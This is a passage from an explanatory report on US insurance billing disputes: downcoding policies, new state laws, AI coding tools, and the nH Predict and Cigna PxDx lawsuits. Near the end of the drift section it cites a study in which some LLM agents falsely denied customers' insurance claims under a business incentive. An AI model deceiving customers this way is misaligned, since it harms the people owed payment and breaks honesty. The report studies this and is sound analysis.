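| Expected loss per visit | $12.50 | $3.93 | $2.37 |
| Loss as a share of the visit's value | 17.6% | 4.7% | 2.4% |

The loss includes both money doctors never collect and the cost of trying to collect it. Medicaid is the worst payer on both counts, since its visits are worth less and doctors resubmit only about a third of its denied claims, compared with about 60% for Medicare and private insurers. Medicaid losses also vary by state, from under 10% of a visit's value in Colorado and Idaho to over 25% in Texas, Illinois and Pennsylvania.

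Some doctors respond by not taking Medicaid patients. Among doctors who moved between states, Dunn and colleagues found that a doctor was 0.8 percentage points less likely to accept Medicaid when the share lost to billing problems was 10 points higher. Among clinics in the same group but different states, the effect was 1.5 points. These effects are small, since about 80% of the doctors studied accepted Medicaid. But typical differences in Medicaid's fees had effects of a similar size (0.6 and 2.2 points), and fees get far more attention. The researchers calculate that if Medicaid paid 10% less and denied claims 20% less often, it could keep the same number of doctors and save about $10 a visit.

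They don't measure what denials prevent, such as fraud or unnecessary care, and Shi's results suggest that the benefit of checking claims can be large. Their data are also a decade old and cover only doctors' claims. For a more recent hospital example, *Where payers stand in the 'AI arms race' with providers*, from Becker's, reports that insurers initially deny more than 15% of Cleveland Clinic's claims, but that the figure falls below 2% after appeals. Insurers therefore eventually pay roughly 13 of every 15 claims they first refused. The hospital's first submissions may have been incomplete, or the insurers may have refused good claims. Either way, both sides spent money on disputes that usually ended in payment, an effort that the clinic's finance chief, Dennis Laraway, calls unsustainable.

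### Downcoding without reading the record

Reviewing a visit properly means reading the doctor's note, which costs too much to do for millions of office visits. Since 2025, several large insurers have instead lowered some level 4 and 5 visits on the basis of the claim or the doctor's billing pattern, leaving the doctor to send in the records and object. Paying for one level lower costs the doctor about $50 a visit on average, according to Advisory Board's *AI scribes can save providers time, but are the costs worth it?*

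Cigna's downcoding policy targets doctors who consistently bill level 4 or 5 for visits whose main diagnosis and other claim details don't suggest that much complexity (Cantrell, 2025, *Cigna's downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups*). Cigna had first planned to apply the policy to all physicians (Texas Medical Association, *Cigna Clarifies Terms, Conditions of Its High-Level E/M Downcoding Policy*). After doctors protested, it estimated that more than 97% of those who often bill these levels would be unaffected (Becker's, *Cigna debuts controversial downcoding policy, on hold for California HMO plans*). Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts compares doctors with their peers and reviews those who bill the top levels unusually often.

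The table draws on *The payer moves quietly cutting reimbursements* (Becker's, spring 2026) and *BCBSTX Implements New E/M Downcoding Policy as Physician Concerns Grow Nationally* (Texas Society of Psychiatric Physicians, August 2026).

| Insurer | Start | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna | October 1, 2025 | Active, but on hold for California HMO plans; Maryland ordered it to stop there |
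| Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts | November 3, 2025 | Active for doctors who stand out from their peers |
| Aetna | Pilot in 12 states | Expanded to its commercial plans in every state it serves except Louisiana |
| Anthem Blue Cross, California | Planned, then postponed | On hold until at least September 1, 2026, during a state review |
| Blue Cross plans in Texas, Illinois, New Mexico, Oklahoma and Montana | July 1, 2026 | Active |

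Doctors object that a claim doesn't contain the facts that determine a visit's level. One surgeon may spend 45 minutes deciding with a patient whether to replace an arthritic knee, and another doctor may spend ten renewing a painkiller prescription, yet both claims can carry the same diagnosis. The American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons' *Downcoding Action Guide* (2026) makes this argument about decisions to operate and the reading of scans. It adds that insurers don't explain how they choose which codes to change, which makes it hard for doctors to adjust.

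Insurers have reason to suspect a doctor who bills level 5 for almost everyone with a minor complaint, and to ask for the doctor's notes. But the billing pattern alone doesn't show which visits, if any, the doctor billed too high.

The psychiatrists' society advises its members to write down the total time of each visit, track their payments and send in records when an insurer pays less. It also passes on the American Medical Association's warning that the insurer's notice may show the billed code unchanged even when the payment has gone down. A policy against heavy coding could also lead to more codes if it relies on diagnosis codes, because a doctor who lists the patient's diabetes and high blood pressure alongside the sore knee looks less like an outlier. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

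Insurers also reduce hospital bills this way. *What To Know About Payers' Downcoding Procedures* (Krueger and Benedict, 2026) describes a Medicare Advantage policy under which Aetna automatically approves certain admissions but pays for them at the lower observation rate. Here the insurer makes the change when it pays, whereas under Medicare's audits hospitals themselves moved patients from admission to observation. Jefferson Health, a Pennsylvania hospital system, sued Aetna in April 2026. It alleges that Aetna paid the lower rate for stays of one to four midnights even when doctors had documented the need for admission, and that this violated Medicare's two-midnight rule and the hospitals' contracts.

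### What the new state laws allow

In March 2026, Maryland's insurance regulator fined Cigna $80,000 and ordered it to end automatic downcoding. The state needed no new law because its prompt-payment rules already require an insurer that doubts a code to dispute the claim and ask for documentation before changing the code. The insurer then has to pay to have the note read, a cost that automatic downcoding avoids.

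In April 2026 the Peterson Health Technology Institute pointed to bills in Missouri and Indiana as signs of a backlash. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1944*, the stricter of the two states' efforts, would forbid insurers to downcode with any automated tool and leave each decision to a physician in the same specialty as the treating doctor. LegiList's *HB 1944* (2026), which tracks the bill, lists no action after a second reading on January 8.

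Indiana did pass a law, though not the bill that the institute named. The Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026), which took effect on July 1, prohibits using an automated tool as the sole basis for downcoding a claim "based on medical necessity" unless someone reviews the patient's medical record. That wording may be narrower than doctors hoped, because an insurer that lowers a visit from level 4 to level 3 can argue that it disputes only the code, not whether the visit was necessary. The act also bans downcoding based solely on the diagnosis, but Cigna says it uses other claim details as well.

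Other parts of the Indiana act may matter more. Doctors have at least 180 days to appeal and can batch similar cases, which spreads the cost of an appeal over many claims. Providers may not use AI to submit a claim unless a person involved in preparing it has reviewed it, which appears to rule out fully autonomous coding. For plans that start in 2027, insurers will generally have only 180 days after payment to take money back, down from two years, unless a court finds fraud or a hospital agrees to different terms. The shorter window makes audits after payment harder and gives insurers another reason to challenge claims before they pay. The downcoding rules don't apply to Medicaid.

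The Illinois General Assembly's *Transparency in Downcoding Act*, which became law in July, lets software select claims for downcoding as long as a person makes or reviews the decision. That person must consider the information on the claim but doesn't have to read the medical record. The law is thus more permissive than the return to manual review that State Representative Sharon Chung's supporters present in the Illinois House Democrats' *Chung's Transparency in Downcoding Act Becomes Law* (2026). If the doctor disputes the result, someone who wasn't directly involved in the decision must review it and read any records the doctor supplies. The law doesn't take effect until 2028, so the Blue Cross policy that began in Illinois in July 2026 can run for 18 months first. It also exempts employers that insure their own workers, an arrangement that covers most Americans with insurance through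 their jobs.

Virginia's new law requires insurers to tell doctors when they downcode a claim and to have a person decide any dispute. The state's own Medicaid program used to cut payment, without using AI, for emergency visits that ended with any of 790 diagnoses it considered avoidable emergencies. The policy began in 2020 and lasted until a federal judge ruled against it in 2023. A patient can arrive with chest pain and leave with a diagnosis of heartburn, so the final diagnosis doesn't show how serious the visit looked at the start.

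None of these laws has been in force long enough for anyone to know how it affects payments. They also still allow insurers to take the simpler step of paying less for every level 4 visit. Indiana requires only 60 days' notice before such a cut.

### Software against software

A practice pursues a denied claim only if it expects to recover more than it spends. Dunn and colleagues estimate that pursuing a denied Medicaid claim costs $14. At that cost, it isn't worth resubmitting a $30 item with a 40% chance of success, since the practice would recover only $12 on average. If software can write and send the appeal for $2, resubmitting becomes worthwhile, and the payer has to deal with a claim that the practice would previously have dropped.

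Providers now leave many denials uncontested, so an insurer can profit from refusing a valid claim. If providers contested every denial, insurers would gain much less from refusing valid claims, which could improve their behavior. But providers would also contest denials of weak claims, and insurers would need their own software to sort through them.

Participants in the Peterson institute's workshop already saw "bot wars," in which automated messages increase the number of exchanges over each prior authorization request. One provider complained of a growing review queue because bots "don't get tired of asking questions." Insurers mostly describe their tools as assistants. Anirban Gangopadhyay, co-founder of the insurer Angle Health, told Becker's that the company's AI flags possible fraud, but a person reviews every flagged claim before the company processes it.

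The institute reports that AI speeds up some steps but finds no evidence of a lower average cost per claim once the price of the software is included. It cites Mello and colleagues' *The AI Arms Race in Health Insurance Utilization Review*, a January 2026 article in *Health Affairs*. By the institute's estimates, one round of a prior authorization request costs the insurer and provider about $70 in total. If AI cut that to $35 but doubled the number of rounds, they would save nothing and still have to pay for the AI. No published figures show how many rounds AI has added, so the lack of proven savings doesn't mean that costs have risen.

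UnitedHealth has said AI could save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and the hospital chain HCA expects to save about $400 million, Roy and S K of Reuters report. These figures can't be added together to get a saving for the whole system. If an insurer saves $100 by refusing a claim, the hospital loses $100, and if the hospital's software wins the money back, the insurer's saving disappears. Both sides save only on work that neither has to do any more. HCA's finance chief has described its AI tools as a response to more denials and underpayment by insurers.

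Hospitals and clinics seem to have bought more AI than insurers have. In a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, health systems accounted for about $1 billion of the $1.4 billion spent on healthcare AI in 2025, and insurers for about $50 million. But UnitedHealth alone hopes to invest nearly $1.5 billion in AI in 2026. The survey probably misses much of what insurers build in-house, so it doesn't reliably show which side is ahead.

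The most promising results come from tools that prevent disputes instead of just speeding up each round. A system might show a doctor during the visit that the plan's guideline supports 12 physical therapy sessions, not the 18 requested, and that it can approve 12 immediately. In a pilot with Cleveland Clinic, the drug-benefit company Optum Rx reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials for missing information, though these are the company's own figures. The Peterson institute doubts that such pilots will spread easily while every plan has different criteria for medical necessity.

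Hospitals are also under pressure to check their own AI before insurers do. Gale (2026), in *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges*, advises them to audit AI-assisted codes as strictly as manual ones and to tie each severity code to objective clinical findings. Such audits should catch some false codes and make the remaining ones harder for insurers to reject, including accurate codes for conditions that cost little to treat.

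Many hospitals' tools could also make the same mistake at once. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied this risk in simulated financial markets. When traders' errors are independent, they largely cancel out in a big market. But when seven language models faced the same 64 trading scenarios, their choices were partly similar in ways that the gap between price and true value didn't explain, and the more capable models resembled each other more. The researchers estimated that adding more models could reduce the variation from these choices to no lower than about half that of a single model. The shared behavior helped when the models had good information, but when all of them read the same false commentary, prices ended five to seven times further from the true value than in the baseline.

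This is only a hypothesis for billing, and Ross and colleagues leave open whether their results apply outside finance. But if hundreds of hospitals used coding tools built on similar models, they could all adopt the same generous reading of a guideline in the same month. An insurer that looks for hospitals that differ from their peers would then find nothing unusual.

### Who pays when an insurer cuts everyone's rates

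AI tools have probably raised some providers' bills, and an insurer that can't tell which codes the tools inflated may cut payments for everyone. Suppose a market has ten equal practices that each receive an average of $120 a visit. Five of them adopt AI scribes, and their average rises to $126. To bring its spending back to the original level, the insurer cuts all its rates by 2.4%.

| | Before | After five adopt | After the rate cut |
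|---|---|---|---|
| Practices with a scribe | $120 | $126 | $122.93 |
| Practices without one | $120 | $120 | $117.07 |

The practices without a scribe lose almost $3 a visit, although their coding never changed. They now have a strong reason to buy one. If they all do, the average bill rises to $126 everywhere, the insurer cuts rates again, and every practice is back at $120 but has a scribe to pay for. Doctors may still value the time it saves them, but the scribe no longer raises income, and a practice that gives it up would be paid less per visit than the others.

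The outcome in this example would be just as unfair if the extra codes were accurate. Practices without scribes would still be treating patients whose conditions they don't fully record, and would now be paid less for treating them.

The Peterson institute warns that insurers' responses may do the most harm to providers that never gained from AI. It cites federal data suggesting that hospitals and other providers without AI tools are more often small, rural or independent. According to the Advisory Board, Daniel Polsky, a health economist at Johns Hopkins University, likewise expects the most sophisticated providers to win, not the lone family doctor in a poor neighborhood.

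Policies that single out unusual doctors should be fairer than a cut for everyone, but they also cause problems for small practices, whose averages vary more by chance. Suppose half of all visits belong at level 4 or 5, and an insurer flags any practice where the share is above 65%. A practice that sees 50 of the insurer's patients in a year would cross that line by luck about 2% of the time, while a practice that sees 5,000 almost never would. Insurers can correct for this, but they rarely publish enough detail for anyone to check whether they do. As scribes push up the average, a large group that uses them also stands out less.

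Small practices also pay more to contest reduced payments. Dunn and colleagues found that practices with one or two doctors had 30% to 40% higher costs than larger ones when billing Medicare or private insurers. A large group can have its billing staff contest every $50 reduction, but a doctor working alone may have to accept most of them or stop seeing the insurer's patients.

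## Did insurers' denial algorithms drift from their stated purpose?

nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how long someone will need care in a nursing facility, may have drifted from its stated purpose. Patients are suing UnitedHealth and Humana over it, and internal documents reportedly show that staff had to keep patients' stays close to the forecast. If so, this was objective drift, in which another goal gradually replaces a system's stated purpose in practice. The term fits Cigna's PxDx less well because Cigna designed it partly to find claims it could deny. The PxDx dispute is over whether doctors really reviewed the denials they signed. All three insurers reject the accusations, and by September 2026 no court had decided whether either tool wrongly caused a patient to lose coverage.

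### A forecast of recovery time

After a stroke or a broken hip, many older people spend a few weeks in a skilled nursing facility before going home. The facility usually earns money for each day they stay. A Medicare Advantage insurer receives a fixed monthly payment for each member, so each extra day costs it money. The insurer has good reason to check that long stays are necessary, but it also saves money when it ends necessary ones.

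Medicare covers a nursing facility stay if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only as an inpatient there. Within an overall limit of 100 days, coverage depends on the patient's needs, not on how long similar patients stayed.

naviHealth, a company that reviews these stays for insurers, began working for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019. A UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020, and in 2024 the company renamed it Home & Community Care, according to Becker's, in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. naviHealth also served Humana. Its tool, nH Predict, compares each new patient with a database of about six million earlier ones, writes Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Potter is a prominent critic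 of the insurance industry.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's fullest account of nH Predict. The tool estimates a patient's length of stay, intensity of therapy and risk of returning to the hospital, as well as how much function the patient will regain and how much help they will need afterward. A family that knows early roughly when a patient will leave can arrange home care or order safety equipment in time.

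The forecast is useful for planning because it describes what usually happens to similar patients. But Medicare's test applies to each patient separately, and some recover faster or more slowly than forecast, so the forecast can't be used to determine whether a particular patient still needs daily skilled care on day 20.

### How the forecast reportedly became a target

In 2023 the health news site STAT reported on internal naviHealth documents. As Potter recounts, the documents showed that the company's target for that year was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, regardless of what the patient's doctor advised.

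On a 20-day forecast, 1% is about five hours. Nobody can predict one patient's recovery that precisely, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. An average still puts pressure on individual decisions, because a coordinator whose patient stays six days beyond the forecast has to offset those days with shorter stays for other patients, even if every long stay was necessary.

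UnitedHealth says that no computer denies care. It describes a process with two kinds of staff:

- About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work with the facilities and families. They can approve care but can't deny it. About 1,500 of them handle patients already in a facility.
- About 122 medical directors, all physicians, decide the cases that coordinators refer to them. UnitedHealth says that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

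A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, likewise called the tool a guide for families and facilities in a statement quoted in the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

Even on this account, the forecast can influence who loses coverage. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a stay, although the coordinators make the final choice. At each review, the coordinator either approves more days or sends the case to a medical director. Suppose that each review of a borderline patient carries a 10% chance of wrongly ending coverage. If the reviews are independent, a patient reviewed three times faces a 27% risk. More frequent reviews near the forecast date would therefore end more stays around that date, even if no medical director looked at the forecast.

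A target for coordinators would have a similar effect. They can't deny care, but they decide when to ask a physician to consider a denial. The physician may be reluctant to disagree with a colleague who has been following the patient for weeks. Counting medical directors' signatures wouldn't show how much independent judgment went into each denial.

The patients suing Humana make a stronger accusation in *Rule 26(f) Joint Status Report and Proposed Discovery Plan* (2025). They allege that nurses and physicians had to follow nH Predict's output exactly instead of judging each case on its merits. In the same report, Humana calls this "categorically false" and says that physicians made every denial individually, using only Medicare's criteria. It adds that nobody used nH Predict for at least one of the named plaintiffs.

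UnitedHealth admits that nH Predict helps to schedule reviews. The 1% target comes from STAT's reporting on company documents. The claim that the tool replaced physicians' judgment remains an allegation.

### What happened to denial rates

In *Refusal of Recovery* (October 2024), the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. They found that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. Post-acute care includes care in nursing facilities, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term-care hospitals. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing facilities alone was about nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

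The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), which requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents, cites the Senate finding that denials more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account but doesn't establish that the tool caused the rise, because naviHealth also brought its own staff, training and review procedures. UnitedHealth submitted a sworn statement that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term-care hospitals, and the judge found the plaintiffs had offered no evidence against it. The overall rate therefore includes many denials that the tool can't have affected.

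Prior authorization also happens before the patient enters the facility, while the lawsuits are mainly about ending stays already under way. UnitedHealth says coordinators haven't used nH Predict for any part of prior authorization since May 2023, which suggests they did use it before then. The year 2020 is an imperfect baseline because many insurers relaxed their authorization rules early in the pandemic. The steep rise for nursing facilities is the most relevant figure because naviHealth uses the tool there. A better test would compare similar patients reviewed with and without nH Predict.

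The Senate staff also reported that a UnitedHealthcare working group had discussed using machine learning to predict which denials of post-acute care patients would appeal, and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such a model to catch bad denials before sending them, or to find denials that nobody would contest.

### Cigna's PxDx and the batch of denials

PxDx is short for "procedure to diagnosis." Suppose a doctor orders a vitamin D test for a patient who is always tired. Cigna's policy might list osteoporosis and kidney disease as reasons to cover the test, but not tiredness. When the laboratory's claim arrives, the software compares the test with the diagnosis code, finds no match, and queues the claim for one of Cigna's medical directors, who can sign the denial.

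Rucker and colleagues at ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that pace, the reviews took about 100 hours in total.

Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure in *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing that contains both sides' positions. It says PxDx was designed to speed up the approval of necessary services and to send claims without a qualifying code to doctors. It also says its medical directors could work efficiently because the medical evidence was already in the coverage policy. In a separate filing, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Cigna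 has also said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

The plaintiffs say that Cigna promised that physicians would decide claims, but that its physicians merely rubber-stamped denials. But the time physicians spent on each claim may matter less than the information they saw. According to Cigna, the medical director saw the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. If the tired patient did have osteoporosis and her doctor hadn't listed it, a review of those items would miss it whether it took one second or ten minutes. To find it, someone would have to request the medical record, which costs more than many of these tests are worth.

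PxDx resembles Medicare's fixed edits, which also reject some combinations of codes automatically. Unlike those edits, Cigna's denials cited a lack of medical necessity. The plaintiffs argue that California law requires a licensed physician, not a computer, to decide whether care is medically necessary.

Providers can also learn from each denial. Cigna says that its letters name the coverage policy behind the decision, so a clinic can look up which diagnoses would have passed. The doctor will then remember to list osteoporosis when the next patient has it, which makes the claim more accurate, but someone may also be tempted to list it for a patient who doesn't. Software that compares only codes would approve both claims.

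PxDx works on bills for care that patients have already received, so a wrong denial causes a financial loss but doesn't block that care. Cigna says most of its contracts bar in-network providers from charging the patient for a denied test. Under those contracts, the doctor or laboratory bears the loss. Patients who went outside the network may have to pay the bill themselves.

### Where the lawsuits stand

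All three cases are proposed class actions. The named patients want to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, which requires the court's permission, called class certification. Each insurer argues that its denials differed too much from patient to patient for a single trial.

In February 2025, the Minnesota court dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. It kept two, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that physicians and clinical staff would make coverage decisions, and the court can check whether the company kept that promise without deciding what Medicare should have covered. In August 2025, a Kentucky court allowed four claims against Humana to proceed.

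In March 2025, a California judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits in the Cigna case. According to Cigna, the plaintiffs couldn't point to anything in their plans that required payment or prohibited a system like PxDx. The judge let some plaintiffs continue under ERISA, the federal law on employer benefits, which requires those who run a plan to act in its members' interests. Some could also continue under California's unfair competition law.

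InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge also found that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, after Cigna submitted an affidavit from one of its doctors. Patients can easily wrongly blame PxDx for a denial, since they see the denial but not the process that led to it.

The UnitedHealth case schedule comes from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), and the Humana schedule comes from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026). The Cigna dates are the ones both sides proposed in August in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

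| Insurer | Claims that remain | Latest schedule |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | Breach of contract; breach of the duty of good faith | Plaintiffs' expert reports due October 14, 2026; later dates under revision |
| Humana | The same two, plus unjust enrichment and fraud | Class certification motion due October 15, 2026; final brief due April 13, 2027 |
| Cigna | Breach of duty under ERISA; unfair competition | Class certification brief due October 29, 2026; final brief due March 15, 2027 |

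An earlier order in the Cigna case set the trial for November 30, 2027. Only two named plaintiffs remain, and Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. A similar case over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

A win for the patients might not establish that the denials were medically wrong. Gene Lokken, the first named plaintiff against UnitedHealth, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to Potter. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that it didn't cover his care after the denial and notes that someone appealed on his behalf. The contract claim depends on who made the decision, so either side could win whether or not Lokken still met Medicare's criteria.

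The plaintiffs apply the same logic to damages, arguing in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that members overpaid for insurance because it promised human review they didn't get. In September, the court let UnitedHealth add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally don't second-guess prices a company has filed with a regulator.

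The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how it developed and used nH Predict, how it evaluated and paid the staff who make post-acute recommendations, and what savings it expected from buying naviHealth. Many of these documents go back to 2017, before UnitedHealth's plans used the tool, so they could show what changed and may be more informative than the verdict. The judge didn't require the source code, the underlying data or the tool's medical guidelines, so the case is more likely to reveal the company's incentives than the accuracy of its forecasts.

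### What a 90% overturn rate means

The "90% error rate" that articles often attribute to nH Predict comes from the lawsuit against UnitedHealth. As Potter explains, the plaintiffs allege that about 90% of challenged denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

At those rates, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18. Those appeals don't show whether the other 9,980 denials were nearly all right or nearly all wrong, because people tend to appeal their stronger cases.

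KFF's figures for all Medicare Advantage plans in 2023 are based on far more appeals, though they cover every kind of prior authorization. Insurers made nearly 50 million decisions and denied 3.2 million requests. Patients and providers appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. Traditional Medicare, which requires approval for few services, made fewer than 400,000 prior authorization decisions that year.

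If exactly 80% of appeals succeeded, reviewers overturned 9.6% of all denials (12% × 80%) and upheld 2.4%. Nobody reconsidered the remaining 88%. If every overturned denial was an error and every upheld one was correct, the error rate for all denials is between 9.6% and 97.6%. If one in five of the unappealed denials was also wrong, the overall rate would be 27.2%.

Even the lower limit on the error rate is uncertain. A doctor may win an appeal by sending a test result that was missing from the original request, so the insurer's first decision may have been reasonable given the information it had. An insurer may also uphold its own mistake on appeal. To measure the error rate properly, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed.

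Patients in nursing facilities have particular difficulty appealing. Many are frail or confused. The insurer generally has to give them at least two days' notice that coverage will end, and they must request a fast appeal by noon the day before it ends. If they stay during the appeal and lose, they may owe several hundred dollars for each extra day.

Because appeals are rare, the insurer also seldom learns when it was wrong. A tool could deny too much care for years while only a few of its denials were reversed.

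### How a forecast can confirm itself

Drift can continue without a new target or a deliberate decision. Suppose half of a group of patients need 14 days in a facility and half need 26, and the tool can't tell them apart. It forecasts the average, 20 days, and the insurer stops paying then. Patients who need 14 days still leave after 14, but the others now leave after 20. The recorded average falls to 17 days, and if the company retrains the tool on these records, its next forecast is 17.

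| Round | Forecast | Average recorded stay | Days lost by patients who need 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 days | 17 days | 6 |
| 2 | 17 days | 15.5 days | 9 |
| 3 | 15.5 days | 14.75 days | 10.5 |
| Eventually | 14 days | 14 days | 12 |

The forecast keeps falling until it matches the needs of the healthier half, even though the patients' needs never change. The tool also looks more accurate after each retraining, because the insurer's decisions bring the recorded stays closer to the forecast. This is another case of performative prediction in which retraining settles on a stable but wrong forecast.

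The example assumes that coverage always ends on the forecast date, that patients leave when it does, and that the company retrains on the shortened stays. Real patients sometimes win appeals or pay to stay longer, which would slow the decline. It isn't publicly known whether naviHealth retrained nH Predict this way.

Nursing facilities can also reinforce the pattern. UnitedHealth says nH Predict gives facilities information about the expected length of stay. A facility that expects payment to stop around day 18 might plan therapy to finish by then, much as long-term-care hospitals timed discharges to Medicare's payment threshold. It might also write fuller notes just before a review to show that the patient still needs daily skilled care. The lawsuits focus on patients and insurers, so they may offer little evidence of either response.

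### Is "drift" the right word?

"Drift" implies that a system began with one purpose and moved toward another. UnitedHealth's memorandum contains an argument against the term, though the company makes it for a different reason. The company points out that Congress created the private Medicare program partly to contain costs, and quotes CMS's view that such reviews help to "reduce inappropriate utilization." If saving money was always part of the plan, shorter stays aren't evidence that the purpose changed.

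Congress wanted private Medicare plans to be more efficient, but the plans must still cover what traditional Medicare covers. Ending a stay early serves both aims only if the patient no longer needed the care. Otherwise the plan saves money by breaking the coverage rule, and its total savings don't show how much came from such cases.

Whether nH Predict drifted from its stated purpose depends on when its forecasts were first tied to a savings goal. If naviHealth built the tool to plan discharges and managers later turned its forecasts into a performance target, then it drifted. If UnitedHealth bought naviHealth expecting the forecasts to shorten stays by a set amount, the tool was doing what its new owner intended, and only the public description was misleading. The documents on projected savings could help show which happened. It would also help to know whether staff had to explain stays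 that ended well before the forecast as well as those that ran past it, because a company using the forecast to check the quality of care would worry about both.

"Drift" does not describe PxDx well by either Cigna's or ProPublica's account. Cigna says it designed the system partly to identify claims that lacked a qualifying diagnosis, and ProPublica likewise reported that the system let Cigna cheaply find claims it had a right to deny. The safeguard of a doctor's review may have weakened, though. A doctor's signature is supposed to mean that a doctor considered the case, but batch approval could reduce it to a formality. Whether Cigna's review was ever more than a formality is a question for the trial.

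AI agents could depart from the rules in a similar way. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 language models on cases that included health insurance claims. Some models falsely denied customers what they were owed when given a business incentive but no instruction to lie.

### Federal and state rules

The main federal rule took effect for Medicare Advantage coverage in 2024. Plans must follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria where these are fully established and base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. A physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review a denial before the plan issues it.

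In February 2024, CMS explained how the rule applies to algorithms, using an example very close to nH Predict. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need post-acute care, but it can't end coverage based on that prediction alone. It has to reassess the patient's condition first. The guidance doesn't prohibit using the prediction to schedule the reassessment, which is what UnitedHealth says its coordinators do.

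States have added their own limits:

- **California**, since January 2025, has required AI tools used in these reviews to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and not to rely solely on data about a group. Only a licensed professional may deny care as medically unnecessary.
- **Texas**, since September 2025, has barred reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part.
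- **Arizona**, since July 2026, has required a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial personally, using independent judgment and without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

Arizona's wording comes closest to addressing doctors' deference to software, but it is hard to enforce. A regulator can check whether a doctor signed a denial and perhaps how long the file was open. It is much harder to establish whether the doctor would have decided differently without the software's recommendation.

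These state laws also don't cover many of the people most affected. Federal law largely overrides state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so the federal rule matters most for a patient in Lokken's position. That override is why the Minnesota court dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth. Employers that insure their own workers are also mostly exempt from state insurance rules.

### Medicare's own experiment

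Traditional Medicare is now testing a similar review. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run through 2031. It covers a short list of services that CMS considers prone to overuse, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for arthritis.

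A provider in these states can request approval in advance. If it doesn't, a contractor reviews the claim before Medicare pays. The contractors are technology companies that use AI to help assess requests, but only a licensed clinician can refuse payment. Providers can resubmit a refused request.

CMS pays each contractor a share of the spending that its reviews avert, adjusted for measures of quality. If the share were 15%, a contractor would earn $1,500 for refusing a $10,000 procedure and nothing for approving it. If it lost the fee for a wrongful refusal only after a successful appeal, it would keep the money about 90% of the time at the 2023 appeal rates for Medicare Advantage. The quality adjustment and the right to resubmit should weaken this incentive, but how much depends on how often CMS checks unchallenged refusals.

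Paying reviewers from savings doesn't always lead to bad decisions. Medicare's recovery auditors also earned a percentage, and Shi found no sign that their audits increased hospital readmissions. But those auditors reviewed stays after the patients had gone home, so a wrong decision cost the hospital money. When a WISeR contractor wrongly refuses a request before treatment, the patient may have to wait or go without.

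## How can gaming be told apart from sicker patients and better records?

Claims alone aren't enough to tell gaming apart from sicker patients and better records. A payer sees how often a provider reports a diagnosis, but not how many of its patients have the condition, so honest coding of sick patients and heavy upcoding of healthy ones can look the same. Researchers can now rank providers by how aggressively they seem to code and estimate what share of an insurer's diagnoses are false. These methods depend on assumptions that researchers can't confirm from claims, so they are more useful for choosing whom to audit than for deciding who cheated.

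### Two providers and a misleading ranking

In the simplest version of Chang and colleagues' model, a provider reports its true diagnosis rate plus 1/(2λ), where a higher λ means stronger deterrence. If 5% of provider A's patients have the condition and its λ is 10, it reports 10%. Provider B has sicker patients, 12% of whom have the condition, and a λ of 30, so it reports 13.7%. A payer that looks only at reported rates will suspect B, although A exaggerates three times as much.

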